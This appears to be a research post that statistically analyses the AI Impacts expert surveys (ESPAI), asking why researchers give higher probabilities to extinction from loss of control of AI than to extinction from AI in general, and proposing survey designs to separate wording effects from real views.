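In 2023 the two tests give different results for the general question. Its share of answers of 10% or more is clearly higher than the 100-year question's, but its mean is not. Between the general and control questions, the means clearly differ but the shares do not. This is probably because the versions differ in different parts of the range. The time limit seems to have moved some answers from 10% or more to below 10% without removing many of the very high ones. The control question seems to have drawn more answers of 30% and above, which fits its wider interquartile range, while the share at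 10% or more hardly changed.

The result for the means therefore depends on a fairly small number of people. If 30 of the 661 respondents to the control question had answered 20% instead of 90%, the 3.2-point difference would disappear. If nine had done so, the difference would no longer be statistically significant. The test is still valid, because the standard deviation already reflects how much such answers vary, and several hundred answers are enough for the calculation to work reasonably well even with a distribution this lopsided. But the difference could come mostly from a minority who think the danger is large, with the typical respondent giving much the same answer to both questions.

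The true difference in means is probably between 0.9 and 5.5 points (the test's 95% confidence interval), so the average answer to the control question is probably between 5% and 34% higher than the average answer to the general one. If answers to the control question were really twice as high, their mean would have been about 32%, far above what this interval allows.

### What do 2022 and 2024 add?

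The 2022 groups, with 149 and 162 people, were too small to reliably detect a small difference on their own. The standard error for a difference in shares is about 5.7 points, so a difference would have to be about 11 points to be statistically significant. If the true difference was four points, the 2022 round had only about a one in ten chance of detecting it. The means differed by 4.8 points, with a p-value of 0.08. AI Impacts was right to mention noise as a possible explanation.

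The difference appeared again in the 2023 round. The direction alone is weak evidence, because if there were no real difference, the second round would have had an even chance of agreeing with the first. But since the 2022 result had already suggested a direction, it is reasonable to use a one-sided test for 2023, which counts only how often chance would put the control question ahead by at least this much. This halves the p-values, to about 0.05 for the shares and 0.004 for the means.

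The gap between the medians looks less like chance because it appeared in both surveys. If the wording had no effect, a median of 10% for the loss-of-control question and a lower one for the general question would occur at most about one time in four with the 2022 group sizes, and one time in six with the 2023 sizes. It would occur in both surveys about 4% of the time.

Combining the means from the two rounds, with more weight on the larger round, gives a difference of about 3.5 points and a p-value of 0.002. These figures probably overstate the evidence slightly, because the 2022 gap attracted attention partly for being surprisingly large, and such differences tend to shrink in repeat studies. The 2023 result alone is the fairer test, and it shows a difference in the same direction.

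The 2024 round cannot yet add much, because the press reports don't include a separate result for the control question. If AI Impacts divided respondents in the same proportions as in 2023, about 745 people answered the general question and 370 the control question. With those numbers, a difference in means of about 3.1 points would be statistically significant by itself. Another gap of three or four points would make chance a very unlikely explanation for the results of all three rounds. If there was no gap in 2024, the combined estimate from the three rounds would fall to about 2.3 points, which would still be hard to attribute to chance.

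### Have others tested the gap?

Grace and colleagues report no significance test in their discussion of the extinction questions, where they describe the answers as "mostly consistent". They did test several other differences in the survey. The shift towards earlier dates for HLMI between 2022 and 2023 was statistically significant (p = 0.0001). In the preprint, they also report that half of the respondents to a question about AI safety research saw an extra example, about bias in AI systems, and that it made no detectable difference (p = 0.56).

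Later reanalyses have focused on other questions. Adamczewski's *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (2024) examined how to turn researchers' answers about dates into a single forecast. Its open-source code could still help with the extinction questions, because anyone can use it to analyse the 2023 data, as AI Impacts' *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* points out. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) does use the extinction data, but only the 1,321 answers to the general question, which it compares with the answers of 241 language models, so it can't show whether the gap between the general and control questions is larger than chance.

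The individual answers would allow better tests than the published averages. For the dates of HLMI, Grace and colleagues used Yuen's test, which compares means after dropping a fixed share of the highest and lowest answers. The same test on the extinction questions would show whether the means still differ without the people who answered 80% or 90%. A rank-based test, such as the Mann-Whitney test, would also limit those people's influence, because it would count an answer of 90% only as higher than one of 60%, not as 30 points higher.

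An analyst could make any of these tests more precise by using the long-run value question to correct for one group having been more pessimistic from the start. People who gave a high probability to "extremely bad" outcomes probably tended to give high answers about extinction too. If the correlation between the two answers were 0.6, for instance, the correction would reduce the standard error of the difference in means by a fifth, from 1.19 to about 0.95 points. Surveying about 50% more people would reduce it by the same amount.

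## Could the wording explain the gap?

Chance is unlikely to explain the difference between the means, and AI Impacts divided respondents at random, so the wording is the next explanation to consider. Grace, who added both questions, wrote in 2022 that the median for loss of control was "weirdly more" than the median for AI in general.

There are two ways a question about part of a risk can get higher answers than a question about all of it. People may think of the same events but judge them inconsistently, because one description makes them seem more likely. Or they may read the questions differently from how AI Impacts meant them, so that the events they consider for the question about loss of control are no longer part of what others consider for the general question.

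### Does a specific story seem more likely?

Besides noise, AI Impacts suggested that the representativeness heuristic might explain the gap. People who use this mental shortcut judge how probable something is by how well it matches their picture of how such things happen, and neglect how many different ways it could happen.

In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman studied the errors that result. In their best-known experiment, students read a description of Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about discrimination. About 85% of them thought Linda was more likely to be a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller. Every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so the first cannot be more likely than the second. They called this the conjunction fallacy, the error of judging two things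 more likely to be true together than one of them is by itself.

The students in that version saw both statements about Linda. Two of the forecasting experiments are closer to ESPAI because each person saw only one version. In one, some people estimated the probability of a flood somewhere in North America in 1983 that would drown more than 1,000 people. Others estimated the probability of an earthquake in California that year causing a flood that would drown more than 1,000 people. The earthquake is only one possible cause of such a flood, but the people asked about it gave higher estimates.

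The other forecast was about a complete suspension of diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union in 1983. Tversky and Kahneman put it to 115 people at a 1982 conference on forecasting, most of them professional analysts. Half saw a version that added a Russian invasion of Poland, and their estimates were more than three times as high.

| Forecast | Broader event | Narrower event | Narrower divided by broader |
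|---|---|---|---|
| Flood in 1983 | 2.2% | 3.1% | 1.4 |
| Diplomatic break in 1983 | 0.14% | 0.47% | 3.4 |
| AI catastrophe (ESPAI 2023) | 16.2% | 19.4% | 1.2 |

The comparison is rough because the first two rows show geometric means, while the last row shows ordinary means, which a few high answers raise more. Still, the gap in ESPAI is smaller than either of the earlier effects. The flood question also has almost the same structure as the control question, since both keep the outcome fixed and name a cause. The analysts' answers suggest that experience with forecasting does not prevent the error.

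Many AI researchers find loss of control plausible. In Grace and colleagues' 2023 survey, 54% of respondents who read Stuart Russell's argument about misaligned goals considered the problem it describes very important or among the most important in the field. Someone who finds "AI advances" too vague to picture may find it easier to imagine people failing to stop a machine.

This explanation can fit almost any result, which weakens it. The 100-year question is also more specific than the general question, but it got lower answers. A defender can reply that a cause adds to the story and a deadline doesn't. That is reasonable, but someone then has to decide which details improve a story, and may be tempted to decide after seeing the answers.

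### Does the general question bring less evidence to mind?

Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed a more precise account in *Support Theory* (1994). In their theory, people judge descriptions of events and not the events themselves. A description brings some evidence to mind, and the strength of that evidence is its support, written s. The probability that a person gives to a description A is:

P(A) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(not A))

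Suppose the general question makes a respondent think of evidence with a strength of 1 for a catastrophe and 19 against it, so they answer 1/20, or 5%. If a question that names loss of control reminds the same person of more evidence for a catastrophe, and its strength doubles to 2, their answer becomes 2/21, or about 10%.

Naming the parts of an event usually increases the total probability people assign to it. Tversky and Koehler asked Stanford students about the cause of a randomly chosen death in the United States. Students who estimated the probability of "natural causes" as a whole gave an average of 58%. Others estimated heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, and their averages added up to 73%.

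This effect is weaker than the one in ESPAI, where one part got a higher answer than the whole. Here the parts added up to more than the whole, but no single part came near 58%. For a part to exceed the whole, the general description has to leave out much of the evidence for that part. Tversky and Koehler thought this happened with the flood, because people who think about a flood in North America do not go through its possible causes and may never think of an earthquake in California.

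It is less obvious that AI researchers would overlook loss of control when asked whether AI could cause human extinction. Loss of control is probably the best-known way that could happen, and some respondents had just read Russell's passage. But many respondents had not thought much about the subject. In 2023, 621 reported having given "very little" or "a little" thought to the social impacts of machines smarter than humans. The survey's example of "a little" is that the subject "has come up in conversation a few times". If support theory is right, the gap should be largest among these people and small among those with a particular interest in the subject.

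A modest wording effect would be enough to explain the gap. The ten invented answers that imitate the general question's 2023 results have a mean of 15.9%. If naming loss of control made the evidence for a catastrophe 45% stronger for each of these ten people, the mean would rise to 19.2%, about the size of the real difference. An answer of 5% would become 7%, and 20% would become 27%. Some people would round 7% down to 5% and others would round it up to 10%, which could be enough to move the median. Anyone who started at 0% would stay there, which fits the fact that the lowest answers are similar in both groups.

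The 2023 data also allow an accidental test. AI Impacts notes in its FAQ that half of the respondents rated everyday and catastrophic AI scenarios, including engineered viruses, authoritarian rulers and a powerful AI system with the wrong goals, before anything in the survey mentioned extinction. These respondents had seen several possible causes of catastrophe before they reached the extinction question at the end. If people normally give low answers to the general question because they do not think of the causes, this half should give higher answers, and the gap should shrink. The comparison would be fair because AI Impacts assigned the two blocks of questions independently.

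The comparison would also be imprecise, because splitting the sample in half raises the standard error of each gap from 1.19 to about 1.7 points, and the standard error of the difference between the two gaps is about 2.4. A drop from 6.4 points without the list to zero with it would show up clearly, but a drop from four points to two probably would not.

### Did some people answer a different question?

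Some respondents may have read the control question as conditional and estimated how likely extinction is if people cannot control advanced AI. The phrase "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" can sound like a fact whose consequences the respondent should assess.

The two readings can produce very different answers. A researcher might think that people have a 2% chance of losing control of AI, and that extinction or disempowerment would follow in half of those cases. The correct answer would then be 1%, but a researcher who took the question to be asking how likely those outcomes are if people lose control would answer 50%.

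A hurried reader could also stop too early, because "What probability do you put on human inability to control future advanced AI systems" is already a complete question. The researcher in this example would answer it with 2%, while another who expects control to fail but the results to be tolerable might answer 60%. The general question is harder to misread this way, since "What probability do you put on future AI advances" makes little sense on its own.

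A minority of respondents misreading the control question could produce the whole gap. Suppose those who read it conditionally gave an average answer of 40%. If everyone else averaged 16.2%, the same as for the general question, about 13% of respondents would have to misread it to raise the mean to 19.4%. If everyone else averaged 12%, because they left out misuse and other causes, 26% would have to misread it.

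This explanation fits the 2023 answers fairly well. A few misreadings would add high answers without changing the typical answer, and the answers to the two questions differed mainly at the high end. Misreading should also reduce the number of answers near zero, since people who think loss of control is almost impossible may still think it would be disastrous. The lowest quarters of answers in the two groups look similar, but if only 13% of people misread the question, the loss of near-zero answers would be too small to see in the published figures.

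Some respondents certainly misunderstood other questions. In 2023, Grace and colleagues discarded answers from 206 of 2,752 people (about 7%) because their probabilities for a milestone fell as time went on, which is impossible. They also suspected misunderstandings on questions about what had driven AI progress, because so many people answered 0% or 100%. The extinction questions have no similar check for consistency. The team discarded only two answers to them, both outside the range from 0 to 100, and a respondent who answered the conditional question would look like anyone else who gave a high probability.

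AI Impacts had test respondents think aloud while they took the survey. This should catch a misreading that most people make, but it might well miss one that affects 13%. If ten people tested the question, there would be about a one in four chance that none of them misread it. Some respondents left comments about how they had interpreted the question, which would be better evidence, at least about the people who wrote them.

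### Did "advanced AI systems" suggest more powerful machines?

Besides naming different causes, the general question refers to "future AI advances" and the control question to "future advanced AI systems". An advance can be ordinary, such as a better translation program or a cheaper chip, while "advanced AI systems" sounds more like machines that outperform people at most things. Respondents who picture ordinary progress when answering the general question will give lower probabilities than those who picture superhuman machines when answering the control question.

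Such respondents would not necessarily be reasoning incorrectly. If a person takes the general question to be about the next few years of gradual improvement, the control question no longer covers part of the same risk, so either answer can be the higher one.

The survey as a whole makes this less likely. Everyone in the 2023 round had considered HLMI in the long-run value question before reaching the extinction question, so few should have taken "future AI advances" to exclude powerful machines. The answers to that first question also give no sign that thinking of such machines raises the estimates. The mean for "extremely bad" outcomes in 2023 was 9%, well below the mean for any extinction question, although the long-run value question's different format makes this weak evidence.

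Asking about "advanced AI systems" rather than "future AI advances" could still make a small difference, and the existing data cannot isolate it. Both questions about "future AI advances" got lower answers than the one about "advanced AI systems", but that question is also the only one that mentions loss of control.

### How could AI Impacts separate the explanations?

A future round could add versions of the question that each change one thing. These are possible wordings, with the result that would support each explanation:

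| New version | Explanation it tests | Supporting result |
|---|---|---|
| "future advanced AI systems causing human extinction..." | The phrase suggests more powerful AI | Answers about as high as for the control question |
| "future AI advances, through loss of control, misuse, war or any other cause, causing human extinction..." | The general question brings less evidence to mind | Answers clearly higher than for the general question |
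| "both that humans lose control of future advanced AI systems and that this causes human extinction..." | Some respondents answer a conditional question | Answers lower than for the control question |

The version that lists several causes would also help distinguish support theory from representativeness, because a list reminds people of evidence without giving them a single convincing story.

Each version of the question would need about 900 respondents for an 80% chance of detecting a 3.2-point difference in the means. A round as large as the 2023 one would have room for three versions, including the existing ones needed for comparison. The 2024 round was too small for two versions.

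Comparing different surveys is a poor substitute. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean answer of 50.5% to a version of the general question, which attendees answered before an event at Harvard University began. That version added a note about AI development continuing "unimpeded" and offered ranges to choose from instead of an empty box. We can't tell how much these changes mattered, because people who attend an event about existential risk from AI are likely to be worried already, and more than two years had passed since the 2023 survey.

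### How much does wording matter elsewhere in ESPAI?

Some other changes of wording in the same survey had similar or larger effects, which makes it easier to attribute a difference of three or four points to wording. Asking about fixed years instead of fixed probabilities raised the expected wait for HLMI from 17 to 34 years in 2023 and, as Grace reported, from 29 to 46 years in 2022.

An even larger difference appears between two definitions of full automation. The definition of HLMI refers to tasks, whereas what the survey calls full automation of labour requires machines that can do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. An occupation is made up of tasks, so once machines can do all tasks they should be able to do all occupations. Full automation of labour should therefore come no later than HLMI, or at most a little later if people think of occupations as more than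 their tasks. The respondents put it decades later in every round:

| Round | Year with a 50% chance of HLMI | Year with a 50% chance of full automation of labour | Difference | Ratio of the two waits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years | 2.7 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years | 3.7 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years | 3.9 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years | 4.1 |

The figures for the first three rounds come from Grace and colleagues, and those for 2024 come from Portfolio. The number of years between the expected dates for HLMI and full automation of labour has fallen since 2022, but only because both dates have moved closer to the present. Respondents still expect to wait about four times as long for full automation as for HLMI.

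This is the closest parallel to the control gap in the survey. In both cases one event implies another, different random groups estimate the two, and one consistent person could hardly defend the order of the answers. Grace and colleagues do not know why this happens with automation. They point out that only the HLMI question includes an instruction to assume that scientific work continues without major disruption. Before the labour question, respondents also estimate when machines will replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then name an occupation that they expect to be among the last automated. Someone who has just thought of a job that machines might never do well is likely to give a late date for all jobs. Support theory would predict this, since the earlier questions bring evidence against full automation to mind.

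The gap between the extinction questions is small compared with these effects. The 2023 means differ by a factor of 1.2, while the format of the HLMI question changed the predicted wait by a factor of two, and the choice between tasks and occupations changed it by a factor of about four. These ratios are only roughly comparable, because a wait can be any length but a probability can't exceed 100%. Still, they suggest that wording could shift researchers' answers by 20%.

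By contrast, the extra example about bias in AI systems had no detectable effect on how much respondents wanted society to prioritise safety research. That question offers five options, and most people can decide whether they want "more" safety research without calculating anything. Wording probably has more effect on the numbers people give for events that nobody has experienced. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a 2026 review of forecasting methods, lists such framing effects among the main limitations of expert surveys.

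### What happened when people saw examples of small probabilities?

The most extreme wording effect on estimates of AI risk comes from a survey of the public rather than of AI researchers. In *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023), a report mainly about experts and skilled forecasters, Ezra Karger and colleagues also asked members of the public with college degrees how likely AI was to cause human extinction. Some of them first saw the odds of other rare events, such as the 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Their estimates were lower by nearly six orders of magnitude. For comparison, a millionfold reduction would turn 5% into 1 in 20 million.

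The experiment changed two things at once, and either could have produced much of the effect. It gave people examples to compare extinction with, and it used a "1 in X" format that made very small probabilities easy to express. Someone filling in an empty percentage box may never consider an answer below 1%.

Grace and colleagues accept that something similar might happen with their respondents, but they think the effect would be weaker because AI researchers know the subject and have quantitative training. AI Impacts argues in its FAQ that a researcher who believes the chance is 0.0001%, and thinks only whole numbers are acceptable, would enter 0 or 1 and has no obvious reason to enter 5. It adds that it would be odd if answers of 5% were failed attempts to express a tiny number while answers of 20% and 50% were sincere. AI Impacts concedes that many of the answers of 0% and 1% may stand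 for much smaller probabilities, but correcting them would not change the median and would barely change the mean.

This is a good reply to the idea that respondents chose the wrong number for a belief they already had. It is less convincing if they had no definite belief before they saw the question. Someone who has never thought about the probability of human extinction might sincerely estimate 5% when asked for a percentage and one in a million after reading about lightning. AI Impacts also responds that nobody seems to have replicated the result, and that even a successful replication would not show that the lower estimates are better.

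Across the extinction questions, the median answer was 9% among respondents who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" about the social impacts of very advanced AI, and 5% among those who had thought about them little or very little. AI Impacts also argues that the reverse would be expected if comparison with rare events made people lower their estimates, because those who had thought more about AI risk would already have met such comparisons. But Grace and colleagues acknowledge that worry may have led people to think about the subject.

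One of the figures they publish on this point looks wrong, so the medians for the extinction questions are safer evidence. They report that 71% of the 1,113 people who had thought a lot about the subject gave more than 10% to an "extremely bad" outcome of HLMI, against 34% of the 621 who had thought little about it. Together, that would be about 1,000 people with answers above 10%. But only 38% of the 2,704 people who answered the question, or about 1,030, gave 10% or more. That leaves about 30 such answers among the remaining 970 people, who had presumably thought about the subject a moderate amount and should fall between the other two groups.

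The experiment by Karger and colleagues gives reason to be cautious about the level of all the ESPAI answers. It has less bearing on whether the general or the control question gets higher answers. Both questions ask for a percentage in an empty box without giving examples of rare events, so any effect of that format on people's estimates applies to both groups.

### Are the answers robust to wording after all?

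Grace and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion from the same results. They cite the similar answers to the four questions in 2023, along with similar results in earlier rounds and among researchers in different regions and sectors, as "robust evidence" that most AI researchers see a non-trivial risk of such a catastrophe. If small wording changes determined the answers, one might expect at least one of the four medians to be 0% or 1%.

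The argument supports its conclusion. If a critic ignores the control question because they think it exaggerates the risk, three medians of 5% remain.

But the four wordings are similar. They all ask for percentages, mention human extinction, and give no examples of rare events, so comparing them does not test the change that had such a large effect on the public. The four measurements are also not independent, because someone who had just entered 5% for an "extremely bad" outcome may have repeated it on the extinction question to be consistent.

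Similar medians are also weak evidence about how the questions differ, because so many people choose 5% or 10%. The robustness argument therefore does not explain why the control question got a higher mean, or give a reason to think that 5% is more accurate than 10%. Grace and colleagues do not claim that it does, and they write in the same paper that large effects from seemingly unimportant changes of framing are a reason not to treat even the average answers as accurate.

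In its FAQ, AI Impacts uses the answers about narrower risks, such as extinction within 100 years, to infer that researchers as a whole put the general risk at 5% or more. The same reasoning applied to the question about loss of control implies that the median researcher should give at least 10% to extinction from AI in general, but the 1,321 people who were asked about that in 2023 gave a median of 5%. The 5% figure still holds because every group reached it directly, but an estimate of the general risk derived from the answers about loss of control would not have the same support.

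## Can the two answers show how much of the risk comes from loss of control?

The general question covers every AI catastrophe and the control question covers some of them, so two simple calculations ought to show how researchers divide the risk. Subtracting the control answer from the general answer should leave the risk from misuse, war and other causes. Dividing the control answer by the general answer should give loss of control as a share of the total. With the published results, both calculations give impossible numbers:

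| Result | General | Control | General minus control | Control divided by general |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median, 2022 and 2023 | 5% | 10% | −5 points | 200% |
| Mean, 2022 | 15.7% | 20.5% | −4.8 points | 131% |
| Mean, 2023 | 16.2% | 19.4% | −3.2 points | 120% |

A probability cannot be negative, and a part cannot be 200% of the whole. The means give less extreme results than the medians, but a share of 120% is still impossible.

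### Why do the medians fail?

No one answered both questions, so subtracting the medians means subtracting one group's estimate of part of the risk from another group's estimate of all of it.

Giving everyone both questions would not fix the calculation. Suppose three researchers answer both, and none of them is inconsistent:

| Researcher | General | Control | Other causes | Loss of control as a share |
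|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 5% | 5% | 0 points | 100% |
| Ben | 10% | 2% | 8 points | 20% |
| Chloe | 30% | 10% | 20 points | 33% |
| Median | 10% | 5% | 8 points | 33% |

Subtracting the medians leaves 5 points for other causes, but the median is 8 points when the subtraction is done for each researcher first. Dividing the medians gives loss of control a 50% share of the risk, but the median of the researchers' individual shares is 33%. Both calculations go wrong because the median in each column can come from a different researcher.

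The same thing happens with real answers to the long-run value question, where each respondent divides 100% among five outcomes. AI Impacts gives the 2023 medians as 10%, 25%, 20%, 15% and 5%, which add up to 75%. Subtracting the first four from 100% would give 30% for "extremely bad", six times the actual median of 5%.

The five means for the same question do add up to 100%. When the same people answer two questions, the difference between the two means equals the average of their individual differences. When two large random groups each answer one of the questions, it comes close. If the wording had no effect on the answers, subtracting one mean from the other would therefore be a fair way to estimate the average risk from other causes.

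Dividing the means is also legitimate, but it doesn't give the average of the researchers' shares. In the example, the mean answers are 15% and 5.7%, and dividing the second by the first gives 38%, while the three shares average 51%. Chloe's share has six times the weight of Ana's in the 38% because her general answer is six times as high.

### Two groups that the survey could not tell apart

Suppose wording had no effect and every respondent was consistent. The survey still could not show how individual researchers divide the risk. Here are two invented groups of four researchers, with the same general answers in both:

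| General answer | Control answer, group A | Share, group A | Control answer, group B | Share, group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 2% | 50% | 4% | 100% |
| 8% | 4% | 50% | 8% | 100% |
| 16% | 8% | 50% | 16% | 100% |
| 32% | 16% | 50% | 2% | 6% |

Everyone in group A thinks half the risk comes from loss of control. In group B, three people think all of it does, and the most worried person thinks almost all of it comes from something else. Someone deciding how to divide money between preventing AI takeovers and preventing misuse would get very different advice from the two groups.

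But the control answers in both groups are 2%, 4%, 8% and 16%. In both groups, the general question has a median of 12% and a mean of 15%, and the control question has a median of 6% and a mean of 7.5%. A survey that asks each person only one of the questions collects two separate lists of answers, and here each list is the same for both groups. Surveying thousands more similar people this way would make the lists more precise, but it wouldn't show which general answer belongs with which control answer.

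These lists can be paired in eight ways that keep each person's answers consistent, and the median share for loss of control ranges from 50% to 100% depending on the pairing. Only the averages are the same in every pairing. Other causes get 7.5 percentage points on average, and loss of control accounts for half of the total probability the four people assign to catastrophe.

### What would consistent answers look like?

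If all researchers were consistent and interpreted the questions as AI Impacts meant them, nobody would give a higher answer to the control question than to the general question. At least half of the 2023 respondents to the general question answered 5% or less, and they would also answer 5% or less to the control question. The control median therefore could not be above 5%, apart from chance differences in who gets which question. The same reasoning applies to the quartiles and the mean.

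The actual results exceed this limit at the median, the upper quartile and the mean, and chance is unlikely to explain the difference in means. So some researchers, though perhaps not many, would probably give a higher answer to the control question than to the general one if they saw each question separately. In 2023, 51% of respondents answered at least 10% to the control question, compared with 47% for the general one. If both groups were perfectly representative, as few as 4% of researchers could account for that difference.

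A small minority could explain the difference between the means only if their answers to the two questions were far apart. If one researcher in ten gave a higher answer to the control question, those answers would have to be at least 32 points higher on average to raise the overall mean by 3.2 points. If one in five did so, 16 points would be enough. Everyone else could be consistent, and the published figures would not show how they divide the risk.

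If the mean for loss of control had been slightly below the general mean, at 16.0% against 16.2%, readers who trusted the respondents to be consistent could have concluded that loss of control made up 99% of the risk that researchers see, with other causes adding only 0.2 points on average. Even then, the 2023 groups were small enough that other causes could have added up to about 2.5 points, or 16% of the total.

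AI Impacts uses the overlap between the questions only to set a minimum for the general risk. Calculating the share that comes from loss of control also requires a reliable figure for the general risk, which the answers about control cannot provide.

### Do researchers equate AI extinction with loss of control?

Researchers may give similar answers because they equate extinction from AI with extinction from loss of control. On this reading, the general question makes them think of machines that people cannot stop, and they consider this so much more likely than any other way AI could cause extinction that the others add little to their estimate. They would then give almost the same answer to both questions, and a small wording effect could explain the remaining gap.

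This is plausible because the outcome is so extreme. A war or an engineered pandemic would cause it only if no survivors could rebuild, whereas an AI system that had taken power might be able to keep that power forever.

Another 2023 question gives a weak reason for doubt. Grace and colleagues asked roughly 650 people how likely it is that at least some leading AI systems in 2043 will have each of eleven traits. Only "take actions to attain power" had a median answer below "even chance", and this trait is central to a well-known argument that AI could cause extinction. But a trait that is less likely than not can still be the main cause of a rare catastrophe, and people could lose control of AI that does not seek power.

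Alternatively, naming loss of control as the cause may have raised researchers' answers to that question. In that case, they might see considerable risk from misuse or war, and consider loss of control only part of the general risk until the control question draws their attention to it.

This reading fits a suggestion in AI Impacts' FAQ that "extinction" may bring different causes to mind than "permanent and severe human disempowerment". Losing control of AI sounds more like disempowerment than like everyone dying, so naming it could make people think more about disempowerment, which they may consider more likely. AI Impacts notes that a number of respondents mentioned such outcomes in their comments.

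A simple formula shows why the survey cannot decide between these readings:

control mean / general mean = share × wording effect

The share is the part of the general answer that respondents attribute to loss of control. The wording effect is the factor by which naming loss of control raises their estimate of that part. It could be above 1 because the control question makes people exaggerate, or because the general question makes them overlook something. In 2023 the left side was 19.4 / 16.2, or about 1.2, and many combinations give that result:

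| Share of the general answer due to loss of control | Wording effect needed |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1.2 |
| 75% | 1.6 |
| 50% | 2.4 |
| 35% | 3.4 |
| 25% | 4.8 |

Wording can have large effects. Tversky and Kahneman more than tripled forecasters' probability estimates by adding an invasion of Poland to the scenario. But those estimates were below 1%, where a small change in percentage points produces a large ratio. An effect that large seems less likely when the average is 16%. If the effect in ESPAI was at most a factor of two, loss of control would account for at least 60% of the general answer, but nothing in the survey confirms that limit.

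Repeating the same questions does not show how much of the risk comes from loss of control. If the mean answer to the loss-of-control question in 2024 matched the 18.3% that Portfolio reports for the general question, loss of control could account for all of the risk, with the wording having no effect. It could also account for only half of the risk, if naming the cause doubled the estimate.

Looking only at researchers who know the subject well could help if wording affects them less. In 2023, 10.3% of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about the social impacts of machines smarter than humans. That would be about 135 of the people asked the general question and 70 of those asked the control question. If their answers varied as much as everyone else's, the standard error of the difference in means would be about 3.7 points, larger than the difference in the whole sample.

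The written comments might be more useful. An analyst could count how many respondents to the general question mentioned loss of control and how many mentioned misuse or war. But respondents who leave comments may not be typical, and the counts would not show how much probability people gave each cause.

### How could a survey measure the share?

A survey that measures the share directly has to ask the same person for the total risk and how that risk divides among causes. Respondents would first answer the general question in its current wording. On the next page, they would imagine that such a catastrophe happens and divide 100% among human inability to control AI, deliberate misuse, war and other causes. If someone answers 8% to the general question and then enters 60%, 25%, 10% and 5%, their estimated risk is 4.8% from loss of control, 2% from misuse, 0.8% from war and 0.4% from other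 causes.

People who answered 0% can still say which cause they consider most likely if they are asked to imagine the catastrophe. The survey would also need a rule for catastrophes with more than one cause, such as a terrorist group releasing an AI system that it then fails to control. Respondents could be asked to choose the main cause, or the survey could include a separate option for combinations.

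This survey could distinguish group A from group B. It should report both the average of researchers' individual shares and loss of control's share of the total probability, because the two can differ a lot. In group B, researchers attribute an average of 77% of the risk to loss of control, but it makes up only 50% of the total probability because the most worried researcher fears something else.

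A second group would estimate each cause first and the total afterwards. If this group gave higher totals than the group that answered the general question first, that would suggest that people overlook some causes when asked only the general question.

The division by itself cannot show whether naming a cause raises the answers. Respondents are dividing up a total they have already given, so no part can exceed it. The survey would therefore also need three groups who see only one cause each, in the form of the existing control question. One would get that question, and the others would get versions about misuse and war. These results would support the two readings:

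| Result | Researchers equate AI extinction with loss of control | Naming the cause raised the answers |
|---|---|---|
| Share given to loss of control in the division | Close to 100% | Well below 100% |
| Loss of control asked about alone, compared with the amount from the division | About the same | Clearly higher |
| Misuse asked about alone | Far below the general answer | Close to the general answer or above it |
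| All three causes asked about alone, added together | Close to the general answer | Well above the general answer |

Suppose the general mean is 16%, and the three groups give means of 19% for loss of control, 15% for misuse and 10% for war. These add up to 44%, far more than the general mean. Some catastrophes could have two causes, but that alone could not explain why the mean for loss of control is higher than the general mean. If the means for misuse and war were 1% each, it would be much more plausible that researchers were thinking almost entirely of loss of control when they answered the general question.

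Both explanations could also be partly true. If loss of control made up 70% of the general answer and naming it raised the estimate of that risk by 70%, the control mean would be about 1.2 times the general mean, as it was in 2023.

If the answers were as spread out as in 2023, each of the five groups would need about 380 people, or about 1,900 in total, for an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference between two means. The 2023 round had enough, with 2,637 answers to the extinction questions, but the 2024 round had only 1,489. A group of 380 would give a more precise estimate of the average share, to within about three points if individual shares had a standard deviation of 30 points.

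### How could listing the causes distort the answers?

People without a firm view may start by dividing the 100% evenly and then adjust too little. The number of options on the list would then affect the result. Suppose a researcher would attribute 80% of the risk to loss of control after careful thought, but in the survey stops halfway between that figure and an even split:

| List of causes | Even split gives loss of control | Researcher's answer |
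|---|---|---|
| Loss of control, misuse, war, other | 25% | 52.5% |
| The same list, with misuse divided into terrorism and misuse by governments | 20% | 50% |
| The same list, with loss of control divided into takeover, accident and slow handover | 50% | 65% |

AI Impacts could measure this distortion by giving different lists to randomly assigned groups. If the total for loss of control barely changed between lists, the result would be fairly trustworthy. If it rose from 50% to 65%, as in this example, a single figure would be misleading and AI Impacts should publish the range.

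Respondents would probably assign too little of their total to causes the list does not name, because "other causes" brings few examples to mind, as support theory predicts. They may also give more to whichever cause comes first, so the software should shuffle the named causes. The list might remind respondents of a danger they overlooked when they gave their total, so they should be able to revise it, as long as the survey also keeps the original answer.

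In the groups that see only one cause, some people may instead misread a question about misuse as asking how likely extinction is if people misuse AI. Some may have misread the control question in the same way. If the same proportion misread each version, the survey could still show roughly which cause worries researchers most, but not how the answers compare with those to the general question. Asking for the probability "both that people misuse AI and that this causes human extinction" would make this misreading less common, and the control question would need the same change.

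## What do questions about specific causes show?

No ESPAI respondent divided the risk of extinction among its causes, so any comparison of loss of control with misuse has to rely on other questions. ESPAI includes some questions about particular dangers, and other surveys have put such questions to AI safety researchers, risk experts and people who have published AI papers. In each survey that covers both dangers, either more respondents worry about misuse than about loss of control, or they give misuse a higher probability. The gap is smallest where respondents estimated the probability of a catastrophe, and none of the surveys compares the two as causes of extinction.

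### Which scenarios worry ESPAI respondents most?

In 2023 Grace and colleagues showed 1,345 respondents eleven scenarios and asked whether each deserves no, a little, substantial or extreme concern over the next thirty years. The scenario that most clearly involves misuse is one where AI lets dangerous groups make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses. Two others involve AI with the wrong goals. In one, a powerful system causes a catastrophe. In the other, AI systems gain a great deal of power and people have less say in decisions.

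The table gives the share of respondents who chose "substantial" or "extreme" concern:

| Scenario | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| AI makes it easy to spread false information | 86% | 83% |
| AI systems manipulate public opinion on a large scale | 79% | 77% |
| AI lets dangerous groups make powerful tools | 73% | 69–72% |
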